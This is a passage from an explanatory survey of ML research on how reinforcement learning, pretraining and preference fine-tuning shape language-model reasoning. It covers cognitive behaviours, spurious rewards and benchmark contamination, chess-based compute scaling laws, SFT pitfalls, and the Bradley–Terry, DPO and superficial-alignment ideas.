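The *Echo Chamber* datasets differ mostly in format and problem type. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied procedures instead. They trained two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps of PPO on Countdown, the number game that Park and colleagues used. Both started with similarly low scores. Qwen's responses became much longer around step 30, and its score finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

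Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to look for four behaviours in the responses:

- *Verification* checks an intermediate result, for example by noting that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high.
- *Backtracking* abandons an approach that isn't working.
- *Subgoal setting* picks an intermediate result to aim for.
- *Backward chaining* starts from the target and asks what would produce it.

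Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did. It even showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times its size and rarely backtracked.

This could be a coincidence, since the two models differ in many other ways. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed chosen behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. With solutions that included backtracking, Llama caught up with Qwen. Longer responses alone didn't help. Llama reached only 30–35% when the chain of thought in the fine-tuning examples was empty or filled with placeholder tokens. Training Qwen on empty chains made it stop exploring the behaviours it already had.

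They also fine-tuned Llama on solutions that displayed the behaviours but reached wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, this model did as well as the one fine-tuned on correct solutions. The comparison separates procedure from knowledge fairly well, because the examples could not teach Llama the right answers but could teach it to check a result and start again. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the attempts in which this led to a correct answer. The wrong solutions presumably still contained a lot of valid arithmetic, so the result doesn't mean that nonsensical solutions would have worked too.

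When fine-tuning had taught Llama all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and reduced backward chaining and subgoal setting. But when the fine-tuning examples paired either of those last two with backtracking alone, Llama kept using them after reinforcement learning. Different tasks would probably favour different behaviours.

Gandhi and colleagues call such behaviours necessary for models to make productive use of longer reasoning. Their experiments support a weaker claim, that adding the behaviours was enough to fix Llama's performance on Countdown. Llama improved to 30% without them, and results from one game can't show what programming or proof writing requires.

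### Putting the behaviours into pretraining text

Fine-tuning on Countdown solutions could have taught Llama tricks specific to Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried to add the behaviours through general mathematical text. They first sampled 200,000 documents from two mathematical web collections, OpenWebMath and FineMath, and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there.

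They then built two small datasets from OpenWebMath, each with 8.3 million tokens, one from documents that showed the behaviours and one from documents that mostly didn't. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. After further next-token training on the first set, Llama improved under reinforcement learning about as much as Qwen had, but after training on the second it improved little. Llama may have picked up some of Qwen's style from the rewritten text, but Qwen rewrote both datasets, so this alone can't explain the difference.

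Changing the data can therefore remove a difference between model families that looked like a fixed property of the models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that *OctoThinker* found that mid-training on high-quality mathematical text substantially improved Llama models both before and after reinforcement learning. (This is a different Wu from the lead author of *The Invisible Leash*.) Qu argues that developers should judge mid-training by how well it prepares a model for the reward, not only by the model's score when mid-training ends. Earlier experiments on combining skills also support this, since models learned rapidly with a few hundred examples of combinations and did not learn without them.

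### Was there an "aha moment"?

DeepSeek's developers reported an "aha moment" during the training of R1-Zero, when the model began to reconsider what it had already written. They made it sound as if the reward had created this self-reflection. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the behaviour.

Gandhi and colleagues' measurements suggest that reinforcement learning did not create verification and backtracking in Qwen, which already did both as a base model. Yue and colleagues also noticed long chains of thought and reflective behaviour in base models' responses. A pilot study by another group, *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (2025), raises similar doubts.

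The same group's *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested several base models with and without a template, the fixed wording that developers put around a question. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer the question, which suggests that it had seen little question-and-answer text. A suitable template helped both the DeepSeek and Llama models. All the models gave answers varied enough for reinforcement learning to select among them. The Qwen2.5 models did best, which may be one reason most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero started from them. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning changed base models in different ways, and that it failed when the problems were too hard for the model to explore.

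Counting reflective phrases is a poor way to settle the question, because a model can write "wait" and then repeat the same mistake. It can also follow a failed attempt with a different one without writing any such phrase. Late in Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown run, Qwen stopped commenting on its attempts and tried one combination after another until it found the right one.

### Rewards unrelated to the answer

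If a reward mostly brings out what pretraining supplied, a bad reward might sometimes work almost as well as a good one. Shao and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which starts at 49.4% on MATH-500. They ran GRPO with five different rewards:

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
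| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

For the third row, the researchers kept only the questions where the model's most common answer before reinforcement learning was wrong, and rewarded that wrong answer. They think this works because many wrong answers come from mostly sound reasoning, and because the model must still finish with a readable answer to get any reward.

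These results did not carry over to other model families. The Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward was random or wrong, and OLMo2-7B improved substantially only when the reward was for correct answers. Even within Qwen, random rewards worked less reliably on smaller and more general models. Many papers that proposed new rewards had tested them only on Qwen. Shao and colleagues reran two of those methods on ten models and found that the gains mostly disappeared outside Qwen.

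Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to code. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained Python. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without it. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses containing code to 95.6%. If nothing else had changed, this shift would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half of the actual gain.

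This depends heavily on the starting model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92% of its responses, but its accuracy was 39.9% with code and 61.5% in prose. Training with correct rewards made it use code less. Shao and colleagues also made models begin their responses by saying they would use Python, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by about 22.

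Code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the reward for boxed answers stopped working on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the reward for wrong answers raised MATH-500 as much as before, perhaps because training also reduced repetition. Rewarding correct answers also still helped. When Python was allowed under that reward, the share of code rose at first and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in prose, which suggests that accurate rewards did more than change the format.

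### How a coin flip can train a model

With a random reward, correct and incorrect responses are equally likely to get a positive advantage. The average advantage is zero for every response, so at first sight training should not push the model in any consistent direction. This holds even if most of the rewarded responses are correct, because then most of the penalised ones are correct too.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clip. GRPO usually takes several small steps on each batch of rollouts, and the clip stops a reward from pushing a token's probability much further than, say, 20% above or below its value at the start of the batch. Once the probability is outside those limits, a reward can only push it back towards its starting value.

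Wu and colleagues give the example of a token that starts at a probability of 50%, with limits at 40% and 60%. Random updates seldom take it past either limit, and the two corrections balance. If the token starts at 85%, the lower limit is 68%, but the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach. The token is then pushed up after a large fall but never pushed down after a rise, so over many batches likely tokens become even likelier.

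Shao and colleagues tested the idea by disabling the clip in three ways. Random rewards then brought no reliable improvement, although a few runs improved by chance. In the first version of the paper, they left the exact mechanism open. In the February 2026 revision, they give clipping as the main explanation and warn that the gains from random rewards don't reflect genuine improvements in capability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is, and cautions that less variety can mean the model settles on a poor solution.

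On this account, a random reward sharpens the base model, much as Karan and Du did by changing how they sampled from it. They got almost as large a gain as the random reward did on the same model just by lowering the temperature, although the two groups' prompts and sampling settings may have differed. Sharpening helps only if the model's most likely answers tend to be right. Clipping therefore can't explain why Qwen gained and Llama didn't, and the difference has to come from what each model had already learned.

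### Memorised test questions

Wu and colleagues suggest that Qwen improved because its pretraining data included the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time, and its continuations contained the right answer for 53.6% of the questions. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems from May 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions word for word and got 2% of the answers right.

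This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's pretraining data. It is weaker evidence that memorisation caused the gains from random rewards, so Wu and colleagues also tested the model on problems it could not have memorised. They generated random arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each. Because the answers have many decimals, they gave partial credit for close answers. Accurate rewards produced steady gains, and the model's typical score rose above its best of 16 attempts before training. Random and wrong rewards gave small, unstable gains at 5 steps and even less at 10, while penalising correct answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

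Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not general mathematical ability, explains the earlier gains. But their test also changed the type of problem, from competition problems to long arithmetic. Choosing a better way to write a solution can help a model on competition problems but makes little difference on long arithmetic. A habit such as writing code could therefore help on fresh competition problems even if it didn't help in this test.

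Shao and colleagues' AIME results are a closer comparison. On the 2024 problems, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's training data ended, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewards for correct answers did clearly better. This fits the memory explanation, although each AIME set has only 30 problems.

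*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch a model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. To find the relevant parts of the network, it assumes that a question was leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This is risky, because a model can also start getting a question right by putting its answer in the required format.

Clipping and memorisation are compatible explanations, because clipping strengthens whatever is already likely, and memorised solutions are both likely and correct. Memorisation also matters for the pass@k dispute because it gives a base model high coverage on old benchmarks without any reasoning, which makes it harder for a reward-trained model to show new abilities. The larger lead that Wen and colleagues found for reward-trained models on the 2025 AIME is consistent with this.

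### What to compare a gain with

Some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning can come from a bad starting prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template greatly lowered its base models' scores, and that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning only restored the performance Qwen2.5-Math-7B had without the template. Shao's group reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, with no training.

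Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a base model prompted with a few worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step, since neither requires any training. The summary accompanying the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a further control. In the original experiment, random rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers, so 7.7 points of the gain depended on knowing which answers were correct.

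## How to divide computing power between the two stages

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide when to stop pretraining and start reinforcement learning. More pretraining gives reinforcement learning a better starting model but leaves less computing power for rollouts. Comparing the options on a large language model would require pretraining it many times. Shen and colleagues used chess instead, where small models can already solve some problems and software can check every move.

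### Pretraining on games, rewards for puzzles

Their ten model sizes ranged from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. The models read and wrote chess in a vocabulary of 81 tokens. Each move took four tokens: the piece, the square it left, the square it reached and a marker for special cases such as check. The training copied the usual stages for language models:

1. In pretraining, the models predicted the next token in human games from the website Lichess. The full collection had 54 billion tokens, and Shen and colleagues removed every game that passed through a position from the puzzles.
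2. In SFT, the models learned from 33,000 puzzles with synthetic reasoning traces. To make a trace, a pretrained 200M model proposed eight first moves and played out several continuations of each. The trace listed these lines of play, and the answer after it was the line that a chess engine rated best. The models therefore reasoned in moves, without any words.
3. In reinforcement learning, the models practised on about 62,000 puzzles with GRPO and eight rollouts per puzzle. The software played the opponent's replies, and a rollout earned a reward of 1 only if every move matched the solution.

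Shen and colleagues compared computing budgets in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. Pretraining uses about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token. Reinforcement learning uses about 10: 2 to generate the token, 2 to check it against the reference model and 6 to learn from it. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using models of 20M, 50M, 200M and 680M parameters.

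### A scaling law for both stages

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from the resources used. Shen and colleagues fitted this one to pass@1 on puzzles of medium-high difficulty:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

- $R$ is the predicted pass@1 after reinforcement learning.
- $L$ is the pretraining loss on games the model hasn't seen.
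- $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount, $10^{20}$ FLOPs.
- $f(L)$ is the pass@1 that the model would reach after the reference amount. The fitted curve is roughly $0.031 + 130\,e^{-12.9L}$, so a model with a loss of 0.55 would reach 14% and one with a loss of 0.50 would reach 24%.
- $g(N,T)$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. It grows with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens $T$ and, about half as strongly, with the logarithm of the number of parameters $N$.

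In this law, pretraining therefore both raises the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning and makes the score climb faster. The evidence for the first effect is stronger. Shen and colleagues ranked the runs by pretraining loss and by fitted pass@1 at various amounts of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.93 at $10^{16}$ FLOPs and 0.99 at $10^{20}$, where 1 means that one ranking predicts the other perfectly.

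The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because it is partly based on extrapolated scores. With the training settings and compute formula above, even the longest runs of the 20M model used less than a tenth of the reference amount, so $f(L)$ for those models comes from extending a line well beyond the data.

The number of pretraining tokens had a correlation of 0.84 with the rate of improvement. In refits that each left out one model size, ten times as many pretraining tokens added just under 2 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, which is a modest effect. On easier puzzles, models with more pretraining still tended to improve faster, but the pattern was less reliable because the best models were already close to the maximum.

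The law's typical error was about 2 percentage points on runs left out of the fit. When Shen and colleagues left out all the 680M models, its error on them rose to about 5 points, so its predictions for larger models deserve less trust.

### The best share changes with the budget

For the 20M model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% of total computing power at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. With a small budget, starting reinforcement learning early didn't make up for a weaker pretrained model. Once the model was good enough, further pretraining helped less than further reinforcement learning on puzzles.

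The fitted formulas show why. With the model size fixed, ten times as much pretraining data removes about 79% of the loss that comes from having too little data, and the next tenfold increase removes 79% of what is left. In the law, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds the same number of points. Under these formulas, reinforcement learning's share of computing power must therefore eventually rise. But the 5% and 32% come from measured runs, so the trend doesn't depend on the formulas alone.

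Shen and colleagues also used the law to find the best combination of model size, pretraining and reinforcement learning at each budget. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50M model was best to 28% at the budget where a 680M model was best. The predicted score hardly changes within a few percentage points of the best split. Within the pretraining budget, the best balance between model size and amount of text stayed close to the one given by standard pretraining scaling laws.

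The best split also depends on how the developer will use the model. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. Using the same computing power for more pretraining could raise pass@16 further. A developer who plans to sample many answers and check them would therefore do more pretraining than one who needs the first answer to be right.

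### Which moves became more likely

Shen and colleagues also used chess to see how the reward changed individual decisions. They estimated a 50M model's probability of playing each legal move before and after reinforcement learning, averaging over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle.

The first test was whether reinforcement learning had only sharpened the model. If so, raising the original move probabilities to one fixed power and rescaling them should give the new ones on every puzzle. After 750 steps, the best-fitting power was 1.35, but it explained only 17% of the difference between the two models. The best power also varied a lot between puzzles, ranging from 1.14 to 2.81 for the middle half of them.

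This rules out uniform sharpening of moves, but not of whole responses, which Karan and Du studied. Shen and colleagues averaged over the reasoning traces before testing, so their test couldn't detect sharpening of whole responses.

They then sorted the changes by whether the correct move was among the model's three most likely moves:

| Correct move before | Correct move after | Where this was common |
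|---|---|---|
| In the top three | In the top three, with a higher probability | Easy puzzles |
| Outside the top three, with a probability below 5% | In the top three | Harder puzzles |
| Outside the top three | Still outside, while the model's favourite wrong move became likelier | Harder puzzles |

On one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model assigned about 95% of the probability to a wrong move. SFT spread the probability over many moves. Reinforcement learning then gradually made the correct move the most likely, though a different wrong move also kept a substantial probability.

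The second row of the table shows that reinforcement learning can change a model's preferences substantially, but not that the model composed a new procedure. The 5% threshold for calling a move "nearly absent" is generous. A move with a probability of 4% turns up in 28% of groups of eight rollouts, which is often enough for training to reinforce it. Many of these moves could therefore have been well within the model's effective support.

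The third row also needs an explanation, because a wrong move never earns a reward. These were test puzzles, and 70% of the puzzles in reward training came from the two easiest levels. Habits that worked on easy puzzles probably carried over to hard ones where they didn't work. This would also help explain why pass@16 barely improved, since gains on some hard puzzles came with losses on others.

The reasoning traces also improved unevenly. After reinforcement learning, the models considered more and better alternatives and mentioned the correct move more often. But they didn't look further ahead, and they still rarely found long solutions.

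### The same test in mathematics

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the study on ordinary text because chess has a tiny vocabulary, a single correct solution to each puzzle and no need for general knowledge. They pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, most of them from mathematical text, and saved 14 checkpoints along the way. They then gave each checkpoint the same SFT and the same reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

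As in chess, language-model checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss reached a higher pass@1 after reinforcement learning, and those with more pretraining improved faster. But the experiment used only one model size, so it can't test the whole law, and Shen and colleagues call it early evidence. It also doesn't show how best to divide computing power for language models, so the 20–28% share from chess shouldn't be read as advice for them.

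### Reward training levels off

In the chess law, more reinforcement learning always brings the same gain per tenfold increase, which can't go on forever because pass@1 can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling the score approaches, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power at which the run has achieved half of its possible gain. The exponent $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises, and was about 2 for the final training recipe, ScaleRL. With $B = 2$, a run achieves 80% of its possible gain at $2C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at $4C_{\text{mid}}$.

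A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the second half. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour.) The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the predictions may not be as accurate for unfamiliar problems.

The ceiling $A$ depends on the training method as well as the base model. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, the fitted ceiling of their early recipe rose from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer responses also raised it. Other choices, such as how to normalise advantages, mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. If a run levels off, a developer therefore can't conclude that it has reached the limit of what pretraining made possible.

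The base model still matters. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, passed the 8B model's final score using one sixth as much reinforcement learning compute, and was heading for a much higher ceiling. In the chess study, only the 20M runs lasted long enough to estimate ceilings. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

The straight line in the chess law approximates the middle of the S-curve, so the two formulas give similar predictions over short distances. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compared them and found that both fitted the data very well. Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the computing power used for fitting, while those for coding and planning varied more. But the formulas give different predictions where the curve flattens, and a developer needs to know where that happens to decide whether ten times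 as much reinforcement learning is worthwhile.

### Good scores that mislead

SFT comes between the two stages, and developers often choose the fine-tuned model with the best score as the starting point for reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that this choice can waste the computing power used for reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with GRPO, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

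Training on the same SFT examples for eight passes instead of two gave a higher score before reinforcement learning but a lower one after it. Training on the shortest solutions also raised the score quickly, but reinforcement learning then improved it less. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so they are easy to learn but may teach it less. For Qwen3-4B, repeated SFT greatly improved the score before reinforcement learning, but the final score was lower than when reinforcement learning started directly from the base model.

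Kang and colleagues looked for better ways to predict the final result. One was the loss on solutions left out of SFT, which eventually rises when a model trains too long on the same examples. Another was pass@64. The table gives rank correlations with the score after reinforcement learning:

| What varied in SFT | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
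| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The loss is missing from the last two rows because losses on different kinds of solutions aren't comparable. Pass@64 can be compared across them, though it takes many samples to measure. The results agree with the *TailSFT* experiment, in which a model with a lower pass@1 and a higher pass@16 did better after GRPO. The larger chess models showed the same trade-off before reinforcement learning, when SFT with reasoning traces gave a higher pass@16 but a lower pass@1 than SFT on bare answers.

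Loss was a good predictor here and in chess, but in Chen and colleagues' graph experiment, models with lower loss did worse under repeated sampling. The chess checkpoints differed greatly in size and training, so loss mostly separated strong models from weak ones. In the graph experiment, loss was used to compare checkpoints from a single run that had learned nearly everything they could. Loss is probably more useful for deciding how much to pretrain than for choosing between similar checkpoints.

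### Rewards during pretraining

All these studies treat pretraining and reinforcement learning as separate stages. *RL Excursions* applied reinforcement learning to earlier checkpoints, and other researchers have tried to apply rewards to ordinary text.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model reads the start of a text, writes a chain of thought and then predicts what comes next. It gets a reward of 1 if its prediction matches the actual text and 0 if not, so any text can supply questions with checkable answers. The method takes much more compute than ordinary pretraining, because the model writes eight chains of thought for a position where ordinary pretraining needs a single pass. The main run took 1,000 steps with 256 positions each, so the model wrote at least two million chains of thought for about 256,000 positions.

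Dong and colleagues started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions. They trained it on text from 4,428 competition mathematics problems, after using a smaller model to filter out tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest remaining tokens, the starting model was right 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly and 1.4% when it reasoned first. After training, it was right 23.8% of the time when it reasoned first.

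They then gave several versions of the model a short round of RLVR:

| Version | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.2% | 52.7% |
| More next-token training on the same text | 10.7% | 13.0% |
| Reinforcement pre-training | 56.3% | 58.3% |

The comparison with next-token training isn't a fair test of the two objectives. The starting model solved problems through long chains of thought, and training it on ordinary solutions seems to have damaged that ability. A base model doesn't have that ability, so the same training couldn't damage it. The gain over the starting model is better evidence, although the test had only 200 questions.

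Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, objected to the all-or-nothing reward and to the use of a model that could already reason. They reward a thought by how much it helps the model predict the next token:

$$r = \log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text, thought}) - \log \bar p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text})$$

The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that isn't given the thought. If the thought raises the probability of the actual next token from 10% to 40%, the reward is 1.39. If the thought lowers it to 5%, the reward is −0.69. A thought can get a positive reward without making the prediction exactly right, so the model gets feedback even where a reward of 0 or 1 would nearly always be 0. The method could apply to every token, but in their experiments Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied it to one random token from each document.

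They applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base and compared it with further next-token training on the same text. All versions then had the same SFT and RLVR. The scores are averages over mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Version | Before SFT and RLVR | After |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| More next-token training | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

RLP's lead over next-token training fell from 5.2 points to 2.6 after later training, although the paper describes the gains as compounding. Ordinary post-training therefore also provides part of the early gain. RLP also uses more computing power on the same text because it generates thoughts. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that it still performed better when the comparison model trained on 35 times as much data to match the computing power used.

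Both methods started with models that had already learned from an enormous amount of text, so they don't replace pretraining and are closer to mid-training with a reward.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing power, and the few disclosures differ widely. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of what it had used for pretraining. They also report that computing power for reinforcement learning increased more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. A chart in xAI's July 2025 launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much computing power as pretraining.

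These figures are hard to compare with the chess results because DeepSeek's is in GPU-hours and the chess study's is in FLOPs. Shen and colleagues warn that equal FLOPs can take very different amounts of time in the two stages. The split a developer chose is also not necessarily optimal. Reinforcement learning may have had a small share of R1-Zero's compute because the method was new.

Reinforcement learning's share of computing power can't keep growing as it did, because each tenfold increase adds more to the total than the last. Starting from R1-Zero's 3.75%, ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise the total computing power used for training by about a third. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Earlier increases added so little that they could be worthwhile even if reinforcement learning used computing power inefficiently,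 as Ord's bit estimates for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggest.

### Why frontier results can't settle it

Ord counts success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems among the achievements of reinforcement learning. Such results measure the finished system and don't show how much each stage contributed, because a new system may have a better base model, different mid-training data, more reinforcement learning and more attempts per problem than the one before it.

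If a model solves an open problem with no published solution, it can't have memorised the proof. But we can't tell from the proof whether the reward made the model more likely to produce a solution that the base model could already write once in ten thousand attempts, or taught it a new combination of known techniques.

To separate these explanations for the frontier models of 2026, developers would have to test the base models on the same problems, with many attempts at each, and check every proof. They would also have to test the models after mid-training and again after SFT, since a solution that first appears after mid-training would otherwise be credited to the reward. For open problems, they would need to run these tests before the solution became public and entered the training data of later models.

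## How preference-based fine-tuning selects among existing abilities

RLVR needs an automatic check, and there is none for most of what people ask a model for, such as a condolence letter or a clear explanation of inflation. People can usually say which of two responses they prefer, though, and preference-based fine-tuning turns those choices into a reward. It can therefore shape almost any kind of response, but only in ways that raters notice and like.

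### From comparisons to a score

Developers ask raters to compare responses because grades are hard to reconcile. Two people who agree that one letter is better may give it six and nine out of ten. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the choices into scores. It assumes that every response has a score $r$ and that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

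$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score does not change the percentages.

The reward model that learns these scores is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Its loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the rater's choice.

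Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue. Response A explains in three sentences that air scatters blue light more than red, and response B is a joke from a web forum. A partly trained reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, which gives a 73% probability that the rater will choose A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and the gradient pushes the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient pushes the scores together almost three times as hard.

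Developers then run reinforcement learning, typically PPO with a KL penalty, and the reward model scores each rollout. As with RLVR, the best policy under the penalty multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting model writes the explanation 1% of the time and the joke 4% of the time. If the reward model scores the explanation one point higher and $\beta = 0.5$, the explanation's odds against the joke are multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which makes it nearly twice as likely as the joke.

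Each response still gets only one score, but the rollouts in a group rarely all earn zero. A reward model ranks bad responses too, so training can start from the least bad one.

### Doing without the reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, runs the same formula backwards. If the best policy is $\pi^*(y)=\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, then the reward must be

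$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$$

Nobody can compute $Z$, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that contains only the language model and its starting copy:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

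Here A is the response that the rater preferred. Unlike reinforcement learning, this needs no rollouts. For the sky example with $\beta = 0.5$, the loss goes like this:

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Implied chance that A wins | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 4% | 50% | 0.69 |
| A rises and B falls | 3% | 1% | 78% | 0.25 |
| Both fall | 0.5% | 0.05% | 86% | 0.15 |

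The last row has the lowest loss, although the model now writes the good explanation half as often as it did at the start. DPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, and the probability the two responses lose goes to responses that no rater compared.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes DPO as stable and computationally efficient but limited to fixed preference pairs, which aren't updated as the model's behaviour changes. The pairs can also include text from other models, so DPO, like SFT, can raise the probability of a response that the model would almost never have written.

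### One continuation among many

A base model given a question about a rash might continue with a doctor's answer, a worried forum reply or five more questions about rashes, all of which occur on the web. Its continuations vary in skill as well as tone. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretrained models can write high-quality code but often write something worse, because good code isn't always the most likely continuation.

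On the *selection thesis*, preference-based fine-tuning makes one kind of continuation the default and adds little else. porby wrote in a footnote that the tuning builds a precondition into the predictor without adding complex new functions. On this view, the tuned model behaves as if every prompt began with a note that a helpful expert will answer. porby also suggested that developers could get similar behaviour by putting a special token for the desired condition in the prompt.

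OpenAI's InstructGPT results gave early support in 2022 to the view that preference-based fine-tuning selects among existing abilities. Raters preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The smaller model almost certainly contained less knowledge, but it had learned to follow the instructions in the prompt, while GPT-3 often just continued the text.

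### The superficial alignment debate

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference data, and produced a strong assistant. The paper proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later tuning teaches it which format to use with people.

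LIMA's success was indirect evidence, so Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared tuned and base models token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At every position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the tokens it ranked lower set the tone, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the two models differed most near the start of a response.

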